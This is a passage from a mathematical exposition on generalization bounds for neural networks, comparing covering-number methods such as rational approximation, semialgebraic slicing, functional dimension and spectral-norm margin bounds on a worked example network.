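The theorem for rational networks holds for weights and inputs of any size. Carrying it over to ReLU networks requires limits on their size, because no rational function stays close to the ReLU on the whole real line. If a rational function stays within a fixed distance of x as x goes to infinity, the ratio of its leading terms is x, so the function also goes to minus infinity as x does, while the ReLU is zero there. Rational approximations therefore work only on a bounded interval, and the weights and inputs must be small enough to keep all values inside it.

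The bound on the gap is not very sensitive to the limit on the row sums. Raising this limit from 101 to 10,000 in the example network increases log A from 197 to about 254, mostly because the outputs can have a larger range. The bound then rises by about 13%.

A weakness of the method is that it requires a limit on the weights, which the bounds from activation patterns do not. Clipping the outputs does not remove this requirement, because the approximation inside the network still needs bounded intervals.

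### Other activations

The proof uses only two properties of the ReLU: its slope is at most 1, which limits the growth of errors, and rational functions of moderate degree approximate it on bounded intervals. The same proof works for any activation with a bounded slope and good rational approximations. Each layer adds the logarithm of the approximation's degree to the entropy per weight.

This covers every continuous piecewise linear activation with finitely many pieces. Boullé and colleagues write such a function with c corners as a sum of c + 1 shifted ReLUs plus a constant. The sum of the approximations has at most c + 1 times the degree of one of them, which adds at most log(c + 1) per layer. The leaky ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs, is a ReLU plus a linear function and needs no higher degree than the ReLU.

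Zhang and Kileel also mention the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Its outputs cannot grow from layer to layer, so the approximation only has to hold on [−ω, ω]. For smooth functions of this kind, polynomial approximations converge exponentially fast on a fixed interval as the degree increases. With ω = 101 and the accuracy required in the first layer of the example network, a polynomial of degree roughly 4,000 is enough. Polynomials are therefore a reasonable choice for the hyperbolic tangent and avoid the common denominators.

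The method does not work for threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. A rational function without poles on the interval is continuous, so it is wrong by at least ½ somewhere near the jump. Counting activation patterns, described in an earlier section, does cover threshold units.

For sine activations, a limit on the weights is essential. Classifiers that output the sign of sin(wx) have a single weight w, but they can shatter arbitrarily large sets if w has no upper limit. The usual construction takes the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and stores the labels in the digits of w/π, so w is of order 10^m for m inputs. If w is at most ω, polynomials of degree of order ω + log(1/ε) approximate sin(wx) to within ε for all inputs between −1 and 1. The degree adds about log ω to the entropy. When ω is of order 10^m, as the construction requires, this term is proportional to m, so the bound's logarithmic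 dependence on the size of the weights has the right order for sine activations.

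## Bounding ReLU networks without approximation, and the methods compared

Replacing each ReLU with a rational function requires limits on the weights and inputs, but the evaluation set F(X) has a finite cover without these limits as long as the outputs are bounded. F(X) is already semialgebraic, so the slicing theorem applies directly once we know how many pieces its slices can have. Zhang and Kileel do not do this, but it needs only their theorem and a classical bound on the number of pieces of a semialgebraic set.

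### The evaluation set as a union of polynomial images

For example, the network f(x) = ρ(wx), with a single weight w, has outputs (ρ(w), ρ(−w)) on the sample (1, −1). These equal (w, 0) when w ≥ 0 and (0, −w) when w ≤ 0, so F(X) consists of the two non-negative half-axes of the plane. Each half-axis comes from one activation pattern, on which the outputs are polynomials in w.

The same is true of every ReLU network. The activation patterns on the sample divide weight space into finitely many cells, and within a cell each output is a polynomial of degree at most L in the weights. If the network has U hidden units, mU polynomial inequalities describe each cell, one for each hidden unit at each sample point. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, the image of each cell is semialgebraic, and F(X) is a finite union of these images. *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters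 in neural networks* (Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma, 2025) uses this piecewise polynomial structure to bound the pseudo-dimension for a different problem, choosing a hyperparameter such as the mixture of two activation functions.

To keep F(X) bounded, we clip the outputs to the interval from −t to t. This adds two conditions for each input, whether the output exceeds −t and whether it exceeds t. Within a cell, each clipped output is either a polynomial or a constant. The number of inequalities per cell rises to b = m(U + 2), which is 902 million for the example network and a million inputs.

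It helps to make the cells closed by requiring an input of at least 0 for each unit that is on and at most 0 for each unit that is off. An input of exactly 0 satisfies both conditions, but the on and off formulas both give 0 there, so the polynomials still agree with the network. The cells overlap along their boundaries, which is allowed in a cover.

### Counting the pieces of a slice

Neither of Zhang and Kileel's lemmas directly bounds K for the image of one cell. Their lemma for polynomial images assumes that the weights range over all of weight space, and its bound may not hold for a single cell because part of a set can have more connected pieces than the whole. Their lemma for semialgebraic sets allows inequalities, but its exponent is the ambient dimension, which is a million here. It also requires polynomials that describe the image in output space. Eliminating the weights to find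 these polynomials could produce an extremely large number of them, since the general bound is exponential in the product of the number of weights and the number of outputs.

We can avoid both problems by counting pieces in weight space. Let E be a plane of codimension j ≤ P in the space of output lists. The weights in the cell whose output lists lie in E satisfy j polynomial equations of degree at most L and the b inequalities of the cell, all in only P variables. The network maps each connected piece of this set of weights to a connected set of outputs, so the part of the image in E has no more connected pieces than the set of weights.

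Zhang and Kileel's component bound for semialgebraic sets now applies with P in place of D. For a cell with 902 million inequalities, the forms of the bound that are exponential in b are useless, because they add at least 1.7 billion to log K. The form with the factor (cb²)^P, where c is an unspecified constant, adds about 3.8 million plus P log c.

It comes from the work of Gabrielov and Vorobjov (2007), in *Approximation of definable sets by compact families, and upper bounds on homotopy and homology*. They had proved a bound with b² earlier, and in this paper they reduce b² to b for the number of connected pieces. They also list an older bound for sets defined by non-strict inequalities, which has no unknown constant. If s such inequalities of degree at most d in n variables define a set, it has at most

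(sd + 1)^n

connected pieces. The case n = 1 is easy to check, because the s polynomials have at most sd zeros in total, and these cut the line into at most sd + 1 intervals.

This older bound is enough because our cells are closed. We write each of the j equations as two inequalities, so the slice has at most ((b + 2P)L + 1)^P pieces. For the example network, the logarithm of this bound is 22.9 per weight, compared with 44 plus the unknown log c for the form with b².

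The image of each cell has dimension at most P, so almost every plane of codimension greater than P misses it. Each image is therefore regular, and their union F(X) is regular with K at most the sum of the images' K values.

### The resulting entropy bound

Let C be the number of cells. For every sample of m inputs, the slicing theorem gives

log 𝒩(F(X), ε) ≤ P log(2tPm^(3/2)/ε) + P log((b + 2P)L + 1) + log(2C).

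The layer-by-layer count from the section on activation patterns bounds C. Its last step now uses 2m polynomials, because of the two clipping conditions per input. Since log C is at most of order PL log(mWL), the whole bound has the form

log 𝒩(F(X), ε) ≤ P log(t/ε) + O(PL log(mWL)).

The bound holds for weights and inputs of any size. With t = 1, a million inputs and a root-mean-square radius of 0.01, the example network has an entropy of at most 115 per weight, or 10.5 million in total. The number of cells contributes 61.5 per weight, the geometry of the slicing theorem 30.5, and the pieces of each slice 22.9. The corresponding total for the approximation method was 202 per weight, including 46 from the range of the unclipped outputs.

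*Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure Has Finite Sample Complexity* (Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) proves a qualitative version of this result for a much larger class of networks. An o-minimal structure is a collection of sets, closed under operations such as union and projection, in which every set of real numbers is a finite union of points and intervals. Semialgebraic sets form one such structure, and adding the exponential function gives another. The sine function on the whole line belongs to none of them, because its zeros are infinitely many separate points.

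Kratsios and colleagues consider a fixed network in which every layer belongs to an o-minimal structure. They prove that for two-class problems, C′(K′ + log(1/δ))/η² examples are enough to keep all gaps below η with probability 1 − δ. The number K′ depends on the architecture but not on the size of the weights. The theorem covers transformers of fixed sequence length, whose softmax layers are not piecewise polynomial. It gives no value for K′, so it cannot be used to calculate how many examples a particular network needs. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish between standard architectures.

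### Clipped outputs and unlimited weights

Ou and Bölcskei's bound for networks with clipped outputs and unbounded weights is of order W²L² log(WL) log(1/ε). It also applies to F(X), because it holds for the uniform distribution on the m sample inputs.

Ou and Bölcskei's bound multiplies two logarithms that the slicing bound adds. As ε shrinks on a fixed sample, the slicing bound becomes smaller, because it multiplies log(1/ε) by P, while theirs multiplies it by a factor of order PL log(WL). At a fixed ε, however, the slicing bound grows like PL log m, while theirs does not depend on m. Ou and Bölcskei first bound the fat-shattering dimension, a version of the pseudo-dimension in which functions must lie above or below each height by a margin. A theorem of Shahar Mendelson and Roman Vershynin then bounds the covering number by a power of 2/ε whose exponent is a multiple of this dimension,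 so all the dependence on depth multiplies log(1/ε).

We can remove m from the slicing bound by passing to a smaller sample. Suppose that N networks, with outputs clipped to [−1, 1], are pairwise more than ε apart in root-mean-square distance under some distribution. Draw 64 log N/ε² inputs from it. By Chernoff's inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's for averages close to zero, and a union bound over all pairs, there is a positive probability that every pair is still at least ε/√2 apart on the drawn inputs. The slicing bound for this small sample then limits N. Solving for log N gives

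log N ≤ C″ W²L² log(WL/ε)

for some constant C″. Since a largest packing is also a net, the same bound holds for the entropy. Compared with Ou and Bölcskei's bound, the product of the two logarithms has become a sum.

This affects how well networks with unbounded weights can approximate Lipschitz functions. Using the additive bound in Ou and Bölcskei's argument removes one of the two logarithms from their lower bound on the root-mean-square error, which is then of order 1/(W²L² log(WL)). Earlier work had already proved a lower bound of this order for the maximum error.

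### A cover from heights inside the cells

We can use the cells more efficiently than the slicing theorem does by recording which heights each network exceeds at each sample input, as for rational networks. The heights are spaced ε apart between −t and t.

Inside a cell of the hidden layers, the record depends on the signs of at most 2tm/ε polynomials of degree at most L. Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns, so the entropy is at most

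log C₀ + P log(4etmL/(εP)) + log 2,

where C₀ is the number of cells for the hidden layers alone. This bound also has the factor P on log(1/ε) and no limit on the weights.

For the example network at ε = 0.01, the hidden layers contribute 54.4 per weight to both bounds. The heights add 11.7 per weight, for a total of 6.0 million, while the slicing argument adds 60.5 per weight. Much of the difference arises because Warren's theorem divides the number of polynomials by P, while the slicing theorem multiplies by P when it splits the radius among the dimensions.

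### The methods side by side

The table gives the bounds up to constant factors, with t constant. In the second row, v is the pseudo-dimension, which is at most of order PL log P. In the third row, ω limits the row sums of the weights.

| Method | Assumptions | Factor on log(1/ε) | Remaining term | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | weights at most B, inputs in [0, 1] | P | PL log(WB) | largest difference over all inputs |
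| Pattern counting with pseudo-dimension | clipped outputs, m ≥ v | v | v log(m/v) | largest difference on the sample |
| Approximation | row sums at most ω, inputs in [−1, 1] | P | PL log(Wω) + P log m + PL log log(ω^L √m) | root-mean-square on the sample |
| Direct slicing | clipped outputs | P | PL log(mWL) | root-mean-square on the sample |
| Heights inside cells | clipped outputs | P | PL log(mWL) | largest difference on the sample |

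The next table evaluates the methods on the example network at radius 0.01. For the rounding and approximation methods, weights are at most 1. The clipped outputs lie between −1 and 1. The last column gives the number of examples at which the bound on the gap falls below 1, for a loss of slope 1 and a single net of radius 0.001.

| Method | Entropy, m = 1 million | Entropy, m = 100 million | Examples needed |
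|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 4.9 million | 4.9 million | 2.6 million |
| Pattern counting with pseudo-dimension | does not apply | 91 million | 1.1 billion |
| Approximation | 18 million | 19 million | 160 million |
| Direct slicing | 10.5 million | 13.8 million | 113 million |
| Heights inside cells | 6.0 million | 8.5 million | 69 million |
| No information about the network | 5.3 million | 530 million | never |

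The last row uses only the fact that the outputs lie between −1 and 1. Cutting this interval into 200 equal parts for each of the m inputs gives 200^m boxes, and taking one member of F(X) from each occupied box gives a cover of at most that size. At a million examples, this trivial cover is smaller than every cover that allows unlimited weights. The pseudo-dimension formula does not apply there, because the explicit bound on the pseudo-dimension is 10.6 million, more than the number of examples. At 100 million examples, every method gives a far smaller cover than the trivial one.

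Rounding needs far fewer examples than the other methods, partly because its cover holds over all inputs, so the union bound applies directly. A cover on the sample requires random signs, and with the constants used here, this difference alone accounts for a factor of 16 in the number of examples.

Rounding also depends on the limit on the weights. If the weights can be as large as 1,000, its entropy for the example network rises from 4.9 million to 11 million. At 100 million examples, the heights then give the smaller cover, and they require no limit on the weights.

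### Why the orders agree

Up to logarithmic factors, all these methods bound the gap by a multiple of √(PL/m), but the factor L has a different source in each. In rounding it comes from errors that are amplified from layer to layer, in approximation from the growth of the degree, and in pattern counting from the weights of early layers, which are counted again in every later layer.

No method can remove the factor L for all ReLU networks with unlimited weights, because the evaluation sets of the label-storing networks of Bartlett and colleagues have entropy of order PL log(P/L) at small constant radii.

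### Which bound to use

If a computer stores the weights in 32-bit numbers, counting the possible settings bounds the example network's entropy by 2.0 million at every radius, less than any figure in the table. For real-valued weights with a known limit on their size, rounding is the natural choice, especially if the limit is small or most weights are zero. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives a version in which the factor on log(1/ε) equals the number of nonzero weights. With 9,100 nonzero weights in the example network, its formula gives an entropy bound of about 0.59 million.

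When the weights are unbounded, the choice of method depends on the loss. For the error rate of a two-class classifier, counting labellings is enough, without a cover. For a continuous loss, using the heights inside the cells gives the smallest explicit bound here. The pseudo-dimension bound is easier to cite and works for any class whose pseudo-dimension we know, but it is much larger at small radii.

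Approximation is most useful for activations that are not piecewise polynomial, such as the hyperbolic tangent, because networks with these activations have no cells on which their outputs are polynomials. For ReLU networks, approximation allows the theorem for rational networks to be reused, but the direct argument needs fewer assumptions and gives a smaller bound.

Direct slicing gives a weaker bound than the heights on the example network, but its leading term depends on the dimension of F(X), and the P in P log(t/ε) is only an upper bound on that dimension. When F(X) has fewer dimensions than the network has weights, the smaller dimension can replace P, which reduces the term.

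## When the functions have fewer dimensions than the parameters

For a ReLU network with hidden units, the dimension k of the evaluation set F(X) is always smaller than the number of weights P, because many settings of the weights produce the same function.

### Rescaling and permuting units

The network's function doesn't change if we multiply a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. Varying c traces a curve in weight space along which the function stays the same, so each hidden unit removes one dimension. The example network has 91,001 parameters and 900 hidden units, so F(X) has dimension at most 91,001 − 900 = 90,101 for every sample X.

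To use this in a cover, we can choose c so that each hidden unit's added constant becomes 1, 0 or −1. That leaves 90,101 free weights and 3^900 combinations of constants. We apply the slicing argument to each combination separately, and taking the union of the resulting covers adds 900 log 3, or about 990, to the entropy. This lowers the bound for the example network by about 1%, from 10.5 million to 10.4 million.

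The 100 units of a hidden layer can also trade places, along with their connections, in 100! ways. These permutations remove no dimension, because the equivalent settings are separate points and do not form a curve. They do reduce the number of functions to cover. Shen (2023), in *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence*, sorts the units of each hidden layer so that their added constants are in descending order. Every function in the class has a sorted setting, and the sorted settings fill only a small fraction of the volume of weight space. Let d₀ be the number of inputs, d_i the number of units in hidden layer i, B the limit on the weights and R the largest Euclidean length of an input. For ReLU networks, Shen's bound is

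𝒩(ε) ≤ (4L(R + 1)(2B)^(L+1) d₀d₁⋯d_{L−1}/ε)^P / (d₁! d₂! ⋯ d_{L−1}!).

It can hold only at small radii, since the right-hand side falls below 1 when ε is large.

For the example network with B = 1, R = 10 and ε = 0.01, the numerator contributes 64.4 per weight to the entropy, or 5.86 million in total. The factorials divide the covering number by about 10^1,422, but this subtracts only 3,270 from the entropy. Shen illustrates the improvement with a layer of 128 units, for which 128! is about 10^215, but the natural logarithm of 128! is only 496. A layer of width W has about W² weights and log W! is about W log W, so the saving per weight shrinks as the network gets wider. Shen notes that the bound still grows with the number of parameters and can be vacuous for heavily overparameterised networks.

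Rescaling depends on the activation and does not work for the hyperbolic tangent, whose networks have only permutations and sign flips as symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) recount in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that the function of such a network determines its weights up to this finite group of symmetries, so the set of functions has as many dimensions as there are weights.

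### Functional dimension

Rescaling makes weights redundant everywhere in weight space, but at some settings a ReLU network has much more redundancy. Grigsby and colleagues measure it locally. Take a weight setting θ and a finite set of inputs, and form the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. Its rank is the number of independent ways in which a small change to the weights can move the outputs. The functional dimension at θ is the largest rank that any finite set of inputs gives. (The definition leaves out inputs at which the outputs are not smooth in the weights.)

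Their first example has seven weights and a ReLU after the output:

f(x) = ρ(uρ(ax + b) + vρ(cx + d) + g).

If d is negative and the other weights are positive, the function is constant up to −b/a, rises with slope ua until −d/c, and then rises with slope ua + vc. Two bends, two slopes and the height g determine it, so the functional dimension is 5. The other two of the seven parameter dimensions correspond to rescaling the two hidden units. If instead c and v are positive and the other five weights are negative, the function is zero up to a single bend and then rises with slope vc, so the functional dimension is 2.

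Grigsby and colleagues prove that the functional dimension is at most P minus the number of hidden units. Some weight settings reach this limit if every layer is narrower than the one before. The example network's layers have equal widths, so this result does not show whether it reaches its limit of 90,101. A unit that stays off for all inputs, even after small changes to the weights, lowers the functional dimension. One such unit in a middle layer of the example network lowers the limit by 200.

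The functional dimension of a very narrow network can be far below the limit. For example, a chain of 100 layers with one unit each has 200 weights and 99 hidden units, so the limit is 101. But each ReLU can only flatten part of the function's graph, so the final graph has at most one sloped piece between two flat pieces. The positions of the two bends and the heights of the two flat pieces determine the function, so the functional dimension is at most 4, however long the chain is.

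For a cover, we need the largest rank on the sample X anywhere in weight space, because this is the dimension of F(X). A smaller dimension lowers only part of the slicing bound. If F(X) for the example network had dimension 10,000, the term that contains ε would fall from 2.8 million to about 0.3 million. The terms that count cells and pieces of slices, 7.7 million together, would stay the same, because the proof counts these cells and pieces in the space of all 91,001 weights. To lower these terms too, we need to describe the same functions with fewer variables, such as the two bends and two heights of the chain.

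Grigsby and Lindsey (2024), in *On Functional Dimension and Persistent Pseudodimension*, compare functional dimension with a local version of the pseudo-dimension. They use the network's own outputs at θ as the heights. The persistent pseudo-dimension at θ is the size of the largest set of inputs for which arbitrarily small changes to θ can move the outputs above and below these heights in every combination. For almost every θ, they prove

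functional dimension ≤ persistent pseudo-dimension ≤ R(θ).

Near θ, each output is a polynomial in the weights, so its derivatives are polynomials too. R(θ) is the largest number of inputs whose lists of derivatives satisfy no linear relation with constant coefficients.

The first inequality holds because, if the matrix of derivatives has rank r, there are r inputs whose outputs can move independently in any direction. For the second, suppose that a linear relation with constant coefficients holds, so that the change in one output is a fixed combination of the changes in the others. When every term is positive, that output cannot decrease, so one pattern of signs never occurs.

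The two ends of the inequality can differ for general polynomial families. For example, with three weights and the four outputs θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ and θ₃ − θ₁² + θ₂², the rank is 3, but the four lists of derivatives satisfy no linear relation with constant coefficients. All 16 combinations of signs occur arbitrarily close to θ = 0, so the persistent pseudo-dimension there is 4. Grigsby and Lindsey conjecture that for ReLU networks the persistent pseudo-dimension equals the functional dimension at almost every weight setting. They leave generalisation bounds based on these local quantities to later work.

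Such bounds will need more than a local count of dimensions. The label-storing network of Bartlett and colleagues has 91,001 parameters, so its functional dimension is at most 91,001 everywhere, yet it shatters 726,327 inputs. It produces the different labellings through large changes to its weights, which neither the functional dimension nor the persistent pseudo-dimension measures.

### The neuromanifold of a polynomial network

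When the activations are polynomials, we can study the set of functions without choosing a sample. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi et al., 2025) uses the word neuromanifold for the set of all functions that a model computes as its weights vary. With polynomial activations, these functions are polynomials of bounded degree, so the neuromanifold is a semialgebraic set in a finite-dimensional space of polynomials. Evaluating a function on a sample is a linear operation, so the dimension of F(X) is at most that of the neuromanifold.

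Their simplest example is a two-layer linear network, f(x) = W₁W₀x. With three inputs, two hidden units and three outputs, it has 12 weights. The product W₁W₀ can be any 3 × 3 matrix of rank at most 2, so the neuromanifold consists of the 3 × 3 matrices whose determinant is zero. It has dimension 8 in a nine-dimensional space, and its degree is 3 because the determinant is a cubic polynomial. The dimension is four less than the number of weights because replacing W₀ with TW₀ and W₁ with W₁T^(−1) does not change the product for any invertible 2 × 2 matrix T, which has four entries. A nonlinear activation rules out most of these transformations. For activations z^r with r large enough, only permutations and rescalings of the hidden units remain at typical weights.

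Marchetti and colleagues first use a geometric argument to connect the neuromanifold's dimension and degree to the number of examples that learning requires. They assume that the target function belongs to the neuromanifold and that each example provides one number without noise. Each example restricts the possible functions to a hyperplane. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many functions in the neuromanifold fit the data. If there are as many examples as dimensions, then for typical data the number of functions that fit is finite and at most the degree, and one more example identifies the target.

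Eight linear measurements of a 3 × 3 matrix leave a line of possible matrices. The determinant is a cubic polynomial in one variable along this line, so at most three of the matrices have rank 2 or less, and a ninth measurement distinguishes them.

With noise, or a target outside the neuromanifold, the argument becomes statistical. Marchetti and colleagues combine Hoeffding's inequality with a net, as in the single-net bound, so the required number of examples grows with the entropy. For a compact neuromanifold of dimension k and degree deg, they give the entropy as

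log 𝒩(ε) = O(k log(deg/ε) + C),

where C depends only on the dimension of the surrounding space. This formula can be far from the best bound, because it multiplies the logarithm of the degree by k. The 100 × 100 matrices of rank at most 5 are the neuromanifold of a linear network with five hidden units. Their dimension is 975, and the formula for the degree gives about e^611, so k log(deg) is about 596,000. The slicing theorem, with the lemma for polynomial images, bounded the whole entropy at ε = 0.01 by about 27,000.

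### Models that must satisfy a differential equation

Symmetries reduce the dimension without changing which functions the model can produce, whereas a constraint reduces it by excluding functions. In the regression models of Koshizuka and Sato, a differential equation restricts the weights to a variety, and the variety's dimension k replaces the parameter count in the main term of their error bound.

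The data are noisy values of a solution of the equation. To turn the equation into finitely many conditions, Koshizuka and Sato choose trial functions ψ₁, ψ₂, … and require the average of ψ_j times the equation's residual (the amount by which the model fails to satisfy the equation) to be zero for each j. If the average is over a single point, the condition requires the equation to hold at that point. Each condition is a polynomial equation in the weights. To find k, they sample allowed weights, compute the rank of the matrix of derivatives of these polynomials at those weights, and subtract it from P.

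For the harmonic oscillator, a mass on a spring, the model is a sum of sines and cosines. An initial position and an initial velocity determine the solution, so k is 2 however many terms the model has. As Koshizuka and Sato added terms, the test error grew with ridge regression, which penalises large weights and ignores the equation, but stayed stable when they used the equation.

They also tested equations discretised on a grid. The table gives the mean squared test error, averaged over ten random initial or boundary conditions.

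| Equation | Weights | k | Ridge regression | With the equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli, linear | 200 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.011 |
| Bernoulli, nonlinear | 200 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.013 |
| Diffusion, linear, coarse grid | 4,010 | 10 | 2.21 | 1.13 |
| Diffusion, linear, fine grid | 8,020 | 20 | 2.14 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion, nonlinear, coarse grid | 2,010 | 10 | 1.12 | 0.26 |
| Diffusion, nonlinear, fine grid | 4,020 | 20 | 1.11 | 0.22 |

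The equation helped in every case, but the experiments support the theorem less directly than they appear to. On the finer grids k was twice as large and the error was still smaller, so k alone does not predict the error. For the nonlinear Bernoulli equation, the general bound on the number of pieces makes log 2K about 220, while k log(kP) is about 5, so the theorem does not explain the improvement. The experiments also enforced the equation with a penalty, so the trained weights satisfied it only approximately.

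The theorem assumes that every nonzero weight vector of limited size produces nonzero outputs on the sample. This fails when there are more weights than examples, as in an oscillator experiment with 33 weights and 20 examples, because some such vector then gives zero on every example. The proof seems to need this assumption only for differences between allowed weight vectors, which is a much milder condition when k is 2.

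A low dimension also does not help if the model cannot represent the solution. When Koshizuka and Sato left the oscillator's true frequency out of the sines and cosines, a model with 17 terms had a test error of 1.435. Of this, 1.430 was approximation error, which more data cannot remove. With 33 terms the error was 1.434.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, measures effective dimension by volume in weight space. Fix a data distribution and draw weights at random from a bounded region that contains a best setting. Let Vol(η) be the probability that the expected loss is within η of the lowest possible value. As η goes to zero,

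Vol(η) ≈ c · η^Λ · (log(1/η))^(s−1)

for some constant c and whole number s ≥ 1. The exponent Λ is the learning coefficient. If there is a single best setting and the loss grows quadratically in all P directions around it, the good weights fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √η. Its volume is proportional to η^(P/2), so Λ = P/2. For other models, 2Λ acts as an effective number of parameters.

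The two-weight model f(x) = a·tanh(bx) shows how Λ differs from a covering dimension. Its functions form a two-dimensional set, so the entropy grows like 2 log(1/ε) whatever the target is. When the target is the zero function, the loss is squared error, and a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, the loss is roughly a²b², which is small whenever either weight is small. The probability that |ab| ≤ √η is √η(1 + ½ log(1/η)), or about 5.6% at η = 0.0001, so Λ, the exponent of η, is ½. For a target with a and b both nonzero, Λ is 1.

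Grigsby and Lindsey prove that near almost every weight setting, weight space splits into r directions that change the outputs on a given sample and P − r directions that do not, where r is the functional dimension, or rank, on that sample. If the loss is quadratic in the r directions, the volume of good weights near that setting is proportional to η^(r/2). Smaller exponents occur at exceptional settings, such as a = b = 0 in the example. Marchetti and colleagues note that the singular points of a neuromanifold often correspond to functions that a smaller network can compute.

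A covering-number bound on the gap holds for every function in the class and every data distribution. Watanabe's theory concerns one particular distribution and a Bayesian learner, which averages over all weight settings in proportion to how well they explain the data. Under suitable conditions, the learner's expected excess error with m examples is about Λ/m for large m. If the example network can represent the true relationship, Λ is at most half of 90,101, so Λ/m is at most about 0.045 at a million examples. The worst-case bounds on the gap for this network were all above 1. But Λ/m is a limiting formula and does not guarantee the error at any particular sample size.

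Joar Skalse argued in a 2023 essay that the theory does not by itself explain why neural networks generalise. The theory implies that a Bayesian learner favours functions that occupy a large volume of weight space, but these need not be the functions that occur in practice. The model sin(100x) + a·tanh(bx) has the same learning coefficients as the model above, but it favours sin(100x) over every other function. It learns quickly if the target is sin(100x), but there is no reason to expect that target. An explanation would have to show that the functions networks favour resemble the ones that occur in practice. Another objection is that gradient descent is not Bayesian averaging.

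Proponents reply that the learning coefficient depends on the data distribution as well as the architecture, so measuring it for networks trained on real data tests whether the favoured functions suit the task. They estimate a local version by sampling weights near the trained ones, which does not require the training algorithm to be Bayesian. This answers part of the objection, since a small measured coefficient shows that the trained network lies in a large region of good weights. It does not explain why real tasks have such regions, which is a separate question about the data and the architecture.

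## Bounds that depend on the size of the weights

A set can have many dimensions and still have a small cover. For example, suppose a box in 1,000 dimensions has sides of length 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and distance is the largest coordinate difference. At radius 0.01, only the six longest sides need more than one interval, so the other 994 dimensions do not affect the covering number. Norm-based bounds for networks use the same effect. They assume a limit on the size of the weight matrices, and the resulting entropy bound depends on that limit and barely on the width.

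Peter Bartlett argued in 1996 that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved a version of this for deep networks in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, and much of the later work starts from it.

### Spectral norm and margin

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A rotation, for example, has spectral norm 1. The ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so a network whose matrices have spectral norms s₁, …, s_L stretches distances by a factor of at most s₁s₂⋯s_L.

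The margin of a classifier on an example is its output for the correct class minus its largest output for any other class. For a network with one output and labels +1 and −1, we take the margin to be y·f(x). With the ramp loss, the error rate on new data is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ plus a complexity term, which shrinks as γ grows. (With several outputs the slope of the loss can be 2/γ instead of 1/γ, because a small change can lower the correct output and raise another one.)

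A margin means little unless we know the size of the weights. If we multiply the last layer by 1,000, every margin grows by a factor of 1,000 and the predictions stay the same. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) uses such rescaling to show that a bound that depends on the margin γ but not on weight norms cannot be valid, since we could make its complexity term as small as we like without changing the error rate. Dividing the margin by the product of the spectral norms cancels the rescaling.

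### Covering one layer by sampling

Let X be the matrix whose m rows are the sample inputs, and let each column of a matrix A hold the incoming weights of one unit. The product XA contains the weighted sums that a layer computes for every input. Let a be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of A's columns, and let ‖X‖ be the square root of the sum of the squares of X's entries.

The cover for such products comes from Maurey's lemma. Suppose a matrix U is a weighted sum of building blocks of size at most 1, with positive weights that add up to β. If we draw n blocks at random with probabilities proportional to their weights, average them and multiply by β, the expected result is U, and the expected squared distance from U is at most β²/n. Some outcome must have a squared distance no larger than the average, so some combination of n blocks lies within β/√n of U.

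In XA, each weight contributes a matrix with a single nonzero column, which is a multiple of one column of X. If the layer has d inputs and W units, scaling these matrices to size 1 and allowing both signs gives 2dW building blocks. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their weights add up to at most a‖X‖. For accuracy ε we therefore need n = ⌈a²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ draws, and there are at most (2dW)^n outcomes:

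log 𝒩 ≤ ⌈a²‖X‖²/ε²⌉ log(2dW).

The width appears only inside the logarithm, but the bound contains the factor 1/ε². Halving the radius requires four times as many draws, whereas a grid needs only one more bit per weight. Suppose that a = 1, the layer has 100 inputs and 100 units, and every input has length 1. At a root-mean-square radius of 0.1, sampling gives an entropy of about 990, while a net of the 10,000 weights gives 30,400. At radius 0.01, sampling gives 99,000 and the net gives 53,000.

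The next step in the paper's proof needs the centres to lie inside the set, but the proof doesn't ensure this, because the sampled matrices can violate the limit on a. Halving the radius fixes this and multiplies the entropy by at most about 4. The figures below use the published constants.

### From one layer to the whole network

The layers combine much as they did when we replaced ReLUs with rational functions, except that spectral norms take the place of row sums. If a cover approximates the outputs of layer i − 1 with error δ, then the error after layer i is at most s_iδ plus the error of the new cover. The layers' entropies add. Each layer's cover depends on the outputs of the previous layer's cover, so the proof never covers the weights.

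Let b_i be the sum of the lengths of the incoming weight vectors in layer i, λ the slope of the loss, and R the largest length of an input. Choosing the errors of the layers to minimise the total entropy gives, at root-mean-square radius τ,

log N(τ) ≤ C²/τ², where C² = λ²R² log(2W²) · (s₁⋯s_L)² · (Σ (b_i/s_i)^(2/3))³.

The exponent 2/3 comes from this minimisation. We can also measure b_i from any reference matrix fixed in advance, because shifting a set does not change its covering number. The identity matrix is a natural choice for residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, and the initial weights are an option for other networks. A union bound over a grid of possible norms makes the theorem hold for all networks and all margins at once, so we can use the norms of the trained network.

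An entropy of order 1/τ² is the borderline case for Dudley's integral. Every halving of the radius contributes the same amount, so the integral grows like a logarithm. Stopping at α = 3C/√m gives a Rademacher complexity of at most

(12C/√m)(1 + log(√m/(6C))),

while the best single net gives a bound of order √C/m^(1/4). Constants still favour the single net when we only ask for a gap below 1, which takes 512C² examples instead of 7,900C². For a gap below 0.1, the integral needs 2.5 million C² examples and the single net 5.1 million C².

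### The example network

The theorem concerns networks without added constants, so we drop them from the example network, which leaves 90,100 weights. Suppose the inputs have length at most 1 and the loss has slope 1. If each hidden matrix is a rotation, every s_i is 1 and b_i is 100 in all layers but the last. C² is then about 73 million, and the single-net bound on the gap falls below 1 at 38 billion examples.

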